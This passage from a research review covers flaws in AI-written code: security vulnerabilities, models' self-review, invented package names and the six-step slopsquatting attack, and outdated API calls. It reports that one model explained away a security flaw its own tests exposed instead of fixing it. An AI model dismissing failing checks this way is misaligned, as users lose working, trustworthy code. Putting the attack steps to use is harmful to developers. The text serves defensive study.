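| Subject of the prompt | Programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling outside input | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

The solver produced a witness for 1,055 programs, a little over half of those flagged. The others rest on pattern matching alone.

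A witness proves that the formula has a solution, but not that the program will run on a 32-bit system or that an outsider can choose n. Many of the "proven" `malloc` flaws may therefore be harmless on a 64-bit machine. The researchers built attacks on seven selected findings, and six succeeded: four memory errors, the cracked password hash and an SQL injection that extracted every record in a test database. These attacks show that some of the flaws are real, but seven hand-picked cases can't validate a rate for 3,500 programs. The two researchers founded the company behind COBALT, and they report no independent check of its verdicts.

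The same caution applies to the comparison with other tools, which used an earlier set of 250 programs that five models wrote from 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of them and had a witness for 90. Six standard analysers, including Semgrep and CodeQL, missed 88 of those 90, or 97.8%. In the other two, they flagged a dangerous text-copying function, not the overflow. The paper concludes that ordinary tools cannot detect overflows in allocation arithmetic, but a tool that doesn't flag an unguarded `malloc` may be right on a 64-bit system. And 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose whole numbers do not overflow, so undetected overflows can't explain those misses.

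There is better evidence that standard analysers miss many flaws. Rahman and colleagues ran real security tests and found that analysers reported the relevant type of flaw in only 15% of insecure programs, and in 12% of secure ones. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues ran CodeQL on 400 vulnerable programs and 400 safe ones. CodeQL did no better than guessing, flagging 150 of the vulnerable programs and 148 of the safe ones.

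### Do different models write the same flaws?

*Broken by Default* reports a gap of 62 percentage points between the most and least affected subjects, but only 14 between the most and least affected models. Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%.

The six models Wu and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same tasks. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of them wrote code that was both working and secure. If each model had succeeded independently at its own rate, we would expect about 107 such tasks.

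These failures are correlated, but the models may not have learned the same wrong ideas. Some security tests enforce a requirement that the prompt doesn't state, which anyone writing the code might miss. Log injection is stronger evidence of a shared habit, because the fix is a single step that the models can write, yet independently developed model families omit it in the same way. The families differ on other flaws. For example, the rate at which models displayed a visitor's text on a web page without sanitizing it fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship but stayed near 100% for Qwen's models.

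*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) examined three office scripts each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and found nine of 17 types of flaw in the work of all three. This is weak evidence, partly because nobody confirmed the findings by hand. The reviewer, Claude Code, could also list at most five flaws per script and listed five every time, so the study can't show whether one model's scripts had more flaws than another's.

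### Can models recognise the flaws they write?

The self-review test in *Broken by Default* used 89 of the 90 programs with a witness. Some models recognised more of their own flawed programs than others:

| Model | Own flawed programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 (68%) |
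| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| **Total** | **70 of 89 (78.7%)** |

These numbers count against simple blindness, and the paper's explanation amounts to unapplied knowledge.

This result has several limitations. The prompt asked the models to look for security vulnerabilities, which an ordinary review might not do. The paper counts programs that a model identified as vulnerable, but doesn't say that the model had to name the proven flaw. Some of the 19 "misses" may even be correct verdicts about a 64-bit system. All five models are also old by December 2026 standards.

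The most serious problem with *Broken by Default* is that no model reviewed any clean code, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 365 of 400 vulnerable programs, a recall of 91%, but it also flagged 305 of 400 safe ones. Claude Sonnet flagged 359 of the vulnerable programs and 268 of the safe ones. Some of the programs labelled safe may contain other flaws. If the models in *Broken by Default* had flagged safe code as often as GPT-5.5 did, 76% of the time, then recognising 79% of the flawed programs would be almost no evidence that they could tell flawed code from safe code.

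In a fairer test, a reviewer chooses between programs written for the same task, so flagging everything doesn't help. Rahman and colleagues ran such a test without asking the model for a verdict. They gave it a finished program to copy out and measured the probability it assigned to each token, first when told to review for security and then when told to review for style. A token that is unlikely only under the security instruction suggests a flaw. One program passed a user's formula to `eval`, a function that runs any code it receives. The model gave the program's own next token a probability below 1% when reviewing for security, against 51% when reviewing for style. When this method picked the least suspicious of several programs, it chose a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for random picks. On a sample where the method reached 77%, a leading model that judged the programs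 directly reached 68%. Reviewing models therefore contain useful information about security, but raw recall exaggerates how well they use it.

### Why asking for secure code only partly works

In *Broken by Default*, a security reminder barely helped, though it should help if a model has knowledge it isn't applying. On the 50-prompt subset, an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow lowered the flagged share from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change for memory allocation.

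Newer models respond much better to requests for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect in six commercial models, whose share of safe code rose from 21.8% to 84.3%. The starting share was low partly because some of the tasks explicitly request an unsafe function. The exact figures are uncertain because a small model judged the results, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated programs.

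Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates knowing a rule from applying it. They had another model predict up to three types of weakness that might arise in a task, and gave the writer only their names and CWE numbers. The results for four small open-weight models were:

| What the prompt added | Safe programs |
|---|---|
| A general request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 44.2% |
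| Names of likely weaknesses only | 88.0% |
| Likely weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 91.2% |

The names contain no instructions for avoiding the flaw, so the models must already have been able to avoid it. They lacked a cue about which rule applied. Models are not very good at producing that cue themselves. The best of six open-weight models that Xu and colleagues tested as predictors included the correct weakness among its first three guesses for 58% of CWEval tasks. In Yan and colleagues' study, warnings that a model wrote for itself before coding reduced insecure output by only 1.9% on average, and by 12.4% for GPT-4o.

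Han and colleagues searched the reasoning that six open-weight models wrote before their final code for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". On CWEval, five of the models used such a word in no more than 26% of the cases where their final code was insecure, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 67%. A model can consider a specific danger without using these words. But even when the words appeared, between 5% and 61% of the programs were insecure, depending on the model and benchmark.

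In one of these traces, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Early on, it noted that the prefix must not contain `#` or `?`, but the check it drafted omitted this rule and rejected only slashes and empty text. It reread the draft, accepted it as sufficient and delivered it. A user who enters `evil.com#` can therefore make the server contact evil.com, because text after `#` is not part of the site's name. This vulnerability is called server-side request forgery.

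### Flaws that models find in existing software

Livshits noted in February 2026 that tools based on language models were increasingly finding unknown vulnerabilities in existing programs, including some that automated tools had already tested heavily or expert testers had examined. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers altogether, and cites reports that the latest models identify vulnerabilities better than traditional analysers do.

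These discoveries are strong evidence that models can find security flaws, but much weaker evidence of how many an ordinary review would miss. They include only successes, and nobody knows how many flaws remain in the same programs. A dedicated search can also spend days on one target, try thousands of inputs and confirm each suspicion by running the program, whereas a pull request reviewer may read the change once.

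They also don't test for a shared blind spot, because people wrote most of the older code. Livshits expects the tools to do just as well on generated code. *The End of Code Review* is less sure. It concedes that a model family may miss the same patterns in review that it tends to write, and recommends reviewers that specialise in security.

### Insecure patterns that reviewers still miss

Rahman and colleagues describe omissions, such as a missing permission check, as the typical flaw in generated code. An omission is harder to notice than a call to `eval` because the reviewer has to imagine the line that should be there. Their scoring method can detect some omissions, because the security reviewer becomes less likely to copy the line just after the gap, where it would have inserted the check.

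The hardest omissions depend on a rule that does not appear in the code. Wu and colleagues found that the six models wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a check close to the faulty line can usually prevent. The rate was 2.4% for server-side request forgery and 0.7% for leaks of confidential data, and both stayed very low after the security reminder. Preventing these flaws requires knowing which addresses the server may contact and which data a customer may see. These results are about writing code, but a reviewer can lack the same information. Rahman and colleagues found that every method of judging code from its text did poorly when the security tests enforced a requirement that the prompt left out.

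An unsafe default can also look like ordinary code. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to import settings from a file. It used a Java library's standard YAML loader, which can create any kind of object the file specifies. The model wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader for the same task, so either might have caught the problem in review, although the study did not test this.

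Models leave some flaws in code even after detecting them. When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, the model tended to justify not fixing it, for example on the grounds that the test was too strict. A reviewer that reasons the same way would find the flaw but not report it.

Flaws that involve several files can also be missed in review, because a diff may show only one of the files. The fix changed more than one file for 65 of the 150 vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues studied, although their selection favoured large fixes. Livshits points out that most security fixes in a public collection are only one or two lines long. But even when a fix is short, the diff under review may not be enough to show that it is needed, as with the online shop's order query.

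## Package names that do not exist

One lookup in a public registry shows whether a package exists, while finding a missing permission check can take an expert. This would make package hallucinations the easiest of the four defects to catch, except that anyone can register an invented name. Once someone does, the lookup succeeds and the defect looks like an ordinary dependency.

### How a model composes a name

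Popular package names occur so often in a model's training data that the model can reproduce them exactly. For less common tasks, it may combine parts of names that usually appear together, which can produce a name that follows naming conventions but belongs to no package.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, prints an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to write JavaScript that collects traces and metrics from a server component. The model correctly loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, whose name gives the type of data and then the way to send it. It also loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which follows the same pattern but doesn't exist. (The part before the slash is a scope. Only its owner can publish there, so nobody else can register this name.)

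Another source of error is that a Python package's import name can differ from its install name. Programmers install the image library Pillow as `pillow` but import it as `PIL`. Code that imports `PIL` is correct, but a command to install a package called `PIL` fetches whatever someone has registered under that name. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its import name or a nickname, so training data contains many wrong install names.

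Few invented package names are close misspellings of real ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, examined 76,489 distinct invented Python names. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, while nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python. The researchers expected many of the names to be packages that existed during training and were later removed, but just 0.17% were.

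Models often invent the same package name again when a prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. They found that 43% of the names reappeared in all ten runs, and 39% never reappeared. A lower sampling temperature reduced the rate of invented names, and very high temperatures raised it sharply. But a low temperature doesn't help when the invented name is the model's most probable answer.

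### From an invented name to code on someone's machine

An attacker can profit from this repetition by slopsquatting, or registering a malicious package under a name that models hallucinate. According to Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term in April 2025 while he and Nesbitt were discussing registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs could show which missing packages developers try to install, and therefore which names are most worth taking.

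Churilov divides the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker puts programming questions to one or more models and notes which packages in the answers don't exist.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI or npm under one of those names.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a related one, for similar code.
4. The model's answer refers to the invented name.
5. The developer's package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
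6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Neither registry reviews first uploads, and registration is free, so the main expense is querying the model. Churilov estimates that a search as large as the one in the study costs about $1,160 in model fees. Installing a Python or JavaScript package can execute code, so the attack can work even if the victim never runs the finished program.

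### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code or the original task required. They then compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

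The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses:

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package |
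|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other, partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. The best of the five does about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did two years earlier. That comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues relied mostly on lists the models gave when asked.

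These numbers come from the paper's fourth version, of November 2026, whose figures replace those in the first three. The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published between then and the experiment as invented. They also counted correct import lines as errors when the import name differed from the package name, as with `PIL`. Some of their figures could not be reproduced from the stored data.

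For the fourth version, Churilov queried the live registries. He counted a name as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If someone had created the package after the model wrote its name, the name still counted as invented. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and import names accounted for the largest part of the drop.

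Built-in modules can cause a similar error. Python's `math` module comes with the language and has no entry on PyPI. Counting such modules as invented added up to 9.4 percentage points to the Python hallucination rates of eight small open models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026). Churilov checked for this error and found no built-in modules among the names suspected of being invented.

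The rate also depends on what people ask for. Across Churilov's five models, about 2–3% of package mentions were invented in answers to Stack Overflow questions, compared with about 5% in tasks based on package descriptions. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found that six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented almost no packages on 189 ordinary tasks, most of which involved well-known libraries.

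All of these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. But Churilov did not test agents that can search for packages, which might make fewer of these errors.

### Names that several models invent

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented package names were each produced by only one of their 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. They concluded that invented names are mostly specific to one model.

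Churilov found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.219 between the nonexistent package names produced by pairs of models. For two lists of equal length, this means about 36% of the names on each list also appear on the other. The overlap expected by chance is close to zero because the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

Each of the five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but 42% of the times that a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of all five models.

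DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different developers, had the highest overlap in invented package names, at 0.342. The overlap between Anthropic's two models was 0.176, almost the lowest of the ten pairs. Switching to another company's model would therefore not reliably avoid the same invented names.

Churilov suggests that models may agree because they learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials, or because they extend the same convention too far. For example, code for the web framework Ember imports modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but come only as part of Ember's main package. Four of the 104 names are like this, and outsiders can't register them. Another 54 are one character away from a registered package.

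The overlap is correlated failure, but it doesn't show that the models share a false belief that people lack. All five models answered the same questions, and the wording of a question can suggest an obvious name. A programmer who had to guess might choose the same name, but neither study collected guesses from people.

### Can a model recognise an invented name?

Before anyone registers an invented name, a reviewer could in principle catch the error from memory. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by asking four models whether real and invented names were valid Python packages. Each model judged names from its own output and from other models' output.

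| Model | Recall on its own names | Recall on other models' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 78% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 78% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 60% | 66% |

Precision was within six points of recall in every case. The figures are probably averages over real and invented names, because CodeLlama called most names valid and its recall would otherwise be much lower.

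Three models did slightly worse on names they had invented themselves, and one did better. This is little evidence that models are especially bad at spotting their own inventions, at least for these older models. Three of the four could usually reject a name they had written, which fits a failure to use what they knew better than a false belief that the package existed. But the test question was about the name itself, and a reviewer reading a long diff has to think of asking it. The test also didn't separate out names that many models invent, and Churilov did not ask the five newer models to judge the 104 shared names.

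Even the best of these scores would be poor in practice, because most package names in real code exist. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 names are invented and that a reviewer judges 89% of each kind correctly. It catches about 45 invented names but also flags about 105 real ones, so about 70% of its reports are false alarms. Real packages released after the reviewer's knowledge cutoff would cause more false alarms.

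Even when a model recognises a bad name, it may not replace it with a good one. Spracklen and colleagues had two models check their own package lists and try again, up to five times, whenever they judged a name invalid. DeepSeek Coder's error rate fell only from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 25.5%.

A registry lookup shows whether a package exists without relying on memory. It takes one request per name, and Churilov made 14,821 requests over two days with no server errors or refusals. Working out which names to look up is harder. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for code from small models, and its first version gave up on 79% of prompts because it kept flagging names as invented packages. Many of these names were ordinary English words or abbreviations from the code. After the researchers fixed the extraction and added a table matching 24 import names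 to their packages, the checker gave up on about 30% of a partly overlapping set of prompts.

Such a table can also create a security hole. If a checker translates every import name into the correct package name before looking it up, it will approve an import name that an attacker has registered as a package. Raj and Sahu's checker therefore looks up the original name first and uses the table only if the registry has no package by that name.

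### Registrations, tests and attacks

By November 2026, about six months after the experiment, someone had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. A registered name isn't necessarily an attack, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of attacks could be from 1 to 23.

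The list of shared names was made public by mistake on 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov sent it to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. If attackers had used the list, they should have registered a larger share of the published names than of the unpublished ones. One of the 104 published names (the empty package) was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. But the main comparison could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

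At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The attackers may have chosen these names because they resembled those of popular packages, a tactic older than language models, rather than because a model suggested them. But the models still suggest these names, which makes them good targets for a new attack if a registry lets someone claim them again.

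In the best-known demonstration, security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 questions to several models and published a harmless, empty Python package under a name that they repeatedly invented. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so this doesn't mean that 30,000 people followed a model's advice. Still, Spracklen and colleagues note that other projects had come to depend on the package, which shows that an invented name can spread through real software.

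Neither Lanyado's test nor the malicious npm package shows a coding agent installing an attacker's code, but it would take little more for that to happen. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent installs such a package, the malicious code can run inside the agent's environment, where it could steal data or attack connected systems.

### Reviewing a name that an attacker has registered

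Until someone registers the package name, installing the package fails, and the automated tests on a pull request will usually expose the mistake. After registration, the warning is gone. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) describes a reviewer then seeing a 400-line change that works and passes its tests, with one new line in the file that lists the project's packages.

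A different model or a person also has difficulty judging the line that names the package, because the line doesn't show who published the package or whether the project needs it. The problem is therefore mainly a knowledge gap. Shared naming habits could still make it worse, because a reviewer that would have chosen the same name may see no reason to check it.

The registry holds some evidence about a package's origin, such as its age, number of releases, author and description. Hillah and colleagues built a checker that uses these details when a package exists. For example, if someone registered the package within the last 180 days and left the author field empty, the checker reports a 30% probability that something is wrong. That number is the researchers' own estimate, which they express as a Beta(3, 7) distribution. After s confirmed problems and f false alarms, the estimate becomes

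(3 + s) / (10 + s + f),

so one false alarm lowers it from 30% to 27%. The low starting point makes the result a request for a closer look and not a reason to block the package.

On 1,734 pieces of code, this check raised ten flags that a plain lookup missed. All ten concerned the same two packages, and the researchers did not find either one malicious. The prompts for this part of the test asked for obscure or invented libraries by name. The result shows that the check can flag unusual packages, but not how many attacks it would catch.

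Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package and its name, but found that a much simpler rule worked as well. The rule flags a package only if the registry lists neither a maintainer nor a link to GitHub. Its average F1 score was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier, but each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. The rule also tends to flag new, legitimate packages. An attacker could probably evade it by adding a GitHub link, though the researchers did not test this.

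They also report that half of the 179 names their checker flagged already existed on PyPI, and describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. That description probably overstates the danger, because 54 of the 90 flags in that half were for names such as `PIL`, which are the correct import names of well-known projects. The checker could have flagged a program that imports Pillow in the normal way.

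The same problem affects Raj and Sahu's comparison of two models. When Llama 3.1 8B failed the check repeatedly, the system passed the task to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71 of 85 tasks (83.5%). Raj and Sahu attribute these failures to the models being from the same family, and found that both often invented the same names. But they did not test a model from another family, many of the prompts were designed to make models invent names, and if the check wrongly flagged correct code, it would do so whichever model wrote it.

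### What the defences achieve and cost

Some defences act before or while the model writes a package name. Retrieval searches a database for suitable real packages and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model on answers without invented names. Liu and colleagues instead prevent the model from writing an unlisted name after an install command.

Their system, PackMonitor, watches the output for `pip install`. From that point it allows only tokens that can still lead to one of the 706,618 names on a list from PyPI. After `pip install scikit-`, for instance, the model can continue with `learn` or `image`, because both packages exist, and it can end the name only when the whole name is on the list. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

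p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A,

for tokens in A, and zero for all others. Tokens often span several characters, so the system follows each one character by character through a compact map of all the names. Building that map takes over four seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

The table compares these methods. Where it gives two error rates, the first is for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which started at 16.1%, and the second is for CodeLlama 7B, which started at 26.3%. The figures for added time come from Liu and colleagues, who timed five small models, and the effects on coding ability come from Spracklen and colleagues.

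| Defence | Measured effect | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Finds every unregistered name | One request per name; false alarms on import names |
| Metadata rule | F1 of 0.99 on very small test sets | Flags new, legitimate packages |
| Retrieval | Error rates of 12.2% and 13.4% | Responses take 10–70% longer |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0% and 25.5% | Responses take 5–94% longer |
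| Fine-tuning | 2.7% and 10.3% | Share of coding problems solved falls from 51.4% to 25.3%, and from 19.6% to 16.4% |
| PackMonitor | 0% for both | Responses take 7–28% longer |

The effect of retrieval depends heavily on the language and the database. Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on eight small models, and it lowered the average error rate by 10.7 percentage points for Python and by more than 23 points for Ruby and Rust. For JavaScript, it raised the rate by 12.7 points on average and made seven of the eight models worse. Prompts that contained made-up package names raised error rates by up to 45 points, and with those prompts retrieval and self-checking worked better than changing the sampling method alone.

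PackMonitor gets zero invented names by design, because the list that limits the model's output is also the list used to check it. A model kept from inventing a name has to write a real one, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether that package suited the task. The models' scores on a standard set of coding problems stayed the same, but those problems rarely require installing anything. The package-name tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not the files in which projects usually list their packages. PackMonitor also needs control over the model's token probabilities, so customers of a closed model generally can't add it themselves.

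Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly so that the model can use new packages, but each update also brings in any name that an attacker has registered since the last one. An older list would block those names along with new legitimate packages. A company could partly avoid this tradeoff by keeping its own list of approved packages, which PackMonitor supports, though Spracklen and colleagues warn that such lists need constant checking and updating.

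The package lookup and origin check need to happen before the install command runs. An agent may install a package while it is still writing the code, hours before it opens a pull request. A reviewer who then rejects the new dependency keeps it out of the shared project, but the malicious code may already have run on the agent's machine.

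## Outdated APIs and unsafe library versions

Even a genuine package from a trustworthy publisher keeps changing. A function that worked in one version may be missing from the next, and a version that seemed safe last year may have a known security hole today. Code that uses a removed function or an unsafe version often looks normal because it matches the examples that models learned from.

### Why models write calls from old versions

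Models use outdated APIs partly because their training data stops at a cutoff date and misses later changes. They can also use an outdated call when the data does cover the change, because the data mixes code for many versions of a library and older functions have had more time to accumulate examples. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls. Training a model to predict this code therefore tends to favour the old call, even if the data also includes a deprecation notice.

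*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) separated the two causes by sorting library releases into those before and after each model's cutoff. It compared functions that changed between releases with functions that stayed the same. For models with cutoffs within the study period, scores on changed functions fell by 4.8 percentage points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed level. GPT-5.5 also did worse on changed functions, especially in the newest releases, even though its cutoff is later than every release in the test. The researchers attribute this to how little code used those releases when the model was trained.

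A call to an old API is not always a mistake. Many projects "pin" a library to an exact version, and Cipollone and colleagues found that these pinned versions are often far behind the latest release. In such a project, a call to the library's newest function may fail.

### One change and its effects

The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, have twice replaced its function for least squares, which finds the line that best fits some data. They deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

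Suppose `x` is a column containing 1, 2 and 3, `y` is a column containing 2, 4 and 6, and we want the slope s in y = s × x.

```python
slope = torch.lstsq(y, x).solution[0]          # old call
slope = torch.linalg.lstsq(x, y).solution[0]   # new call
```

Both calls give the correct slope, 2, in versions that support them. The old call runs normally in PyTorch 1.8, runs with a warning in 1.9, and stops in current versions with an error that names the replacement.

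The new function also takes its inputs in the opposite order. A model that updates the name but keeps the old order writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(y, x)`. This call solves x = s × y and returns 0.5 without a warning or error. A reviewer that checks only whether `torch.linalg.lstsq` is the current function could easily approve the call.

A repair tool therefore has to do more than swap names. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested one that inserts the new name and has the model rewrite the rest of the call. It fixed over 85% of the deprecated calls from each open model they tested.

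### How often models use outdated functions

For their main experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues found real Python functions that used either a deprecated API call or its replacement, drawn from 145 such pairs. They cut each function off just before the call and asked GPT-3.5 and six small open models to continue. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rate of deprecated usage as 25–38% across eight libraries. About a third of the 28,125 prompts came from functions that originally used the deprecated call, and the surrounding code in those prompts may have encouraged the models to use it.

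*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) told models which library version to write for and checked their code with hidden tests. The largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48–51% of the 328 problems. The versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training. Models did much better after seeing the error from a failed test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, improved from 48.8% to 65.9%.

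Some of these failures would not stop a program from working. In one problem, GPT-4o mini used a deprecated parameter, `bw`, to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. The benchmark's test rejected the answer, but that version still accepts `bw` and only prints a warning.

Newer models do better, but they still have more trouble with functions that have changed. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They called a function stable if its name and parameters were the same in every version covered, and evolving if maintainers had added, removed or modified it. They identified the functions in each version by checking its documentation and by installing and inspecting it. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from descriptions, and recall their parameters. The table gives average scores out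 of 100.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores decline on newer library versions, which the averages don't show. On PyTorch, the score gap between stable and evolving functions grew from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 7.5 to 24.8 for GPT-5.1. Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened by about as much. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores declined at almost the same rate.

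Recently added functions also appear less often in public code than older ones, so part of this decline may come from their rarity rather than from models confusing versions.

### Why stating the version did not help

In the task with missing calls, giving models a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10–20 points. Adding the version number as well made almost no difference. For evolving PyTorch functions, the version number raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 1.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.6, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.1.

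Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models mostly can't connect a version number with that version's contents. The missing-call task is weak evidence for this, because for most models only about 1% of answers named a function from the wrong version. Most wrong answers named another function that existed in the right version, or one that had never existed, and giving the model a version number can do little to prevent those errors.

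The parameter task gives better evidence. Every prompt stated the version, but for functions whose parameters had changed between versions, 4% to 14% of the parameters that models listed belonged to a different version.

A search tool could supply the missing facts, but only if the model uses it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had web search available for 16,444 PyTorch tasks and never used it. The instructions told it to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. Even without that instruction, little would prompt a model to check outdated functions, because they are often the ones it learned best.

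### Do models follow documentation that contradicts their training?

Ashik and colleagues put information about API changes directly into the prompt. They collected 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023, which was later than the cutoffs of the 11 models they tested. Some prompts gave only a short description of the change, such as that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. Others added the function's full documentation.

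With the description alone, 75% of programs tried to use the update, and 43% of those ran. With documentation, 93% tried to use it, and 66% of those ran. Asking the models to reason and then check their own code raised that 66% to about 78%, and most of the gain came from the checking.

Models had the most trouble with changes to an existing function. When they were given documentation, 58% of the programs that attempted such a change ran, compared with about 77% when a different function replaced the old one. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models keep using a familiar pattern when only a parameter has changed.

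Programs still failed after self-checking for several reasons. Of 195 programs that ignored the change, 16% used only the old function and 42% left out the new function or parameter. Of 781 that attempted the change but failed to run, 27% had wrong parameters, and some had errors unrelated to the update. The success rates may also be too high, because any program that runs counts as a success, which would include the one with the reversed least-squares call.

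These models range from CodeLlama to GPT-4o mini, which performed best. They are old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of December 2026 follow documentation.

Documentation can also be missing or describe the wrong version. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues (2026) instead gave models relevant parts of the installed library's source code, so the version always matched. On 316 tasks run under older and newer library versions, this worked better than retrieving documentation.

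Other researchers try to correct the model itself. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) edits a model's stored knowledge so that it recommends the replacement function, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tries to remove the deprecated one. Either approach could cause new errors in a project that must stay on an old library version, where the deprecated function is the right choice.

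### Versions that are unsafe or do not install

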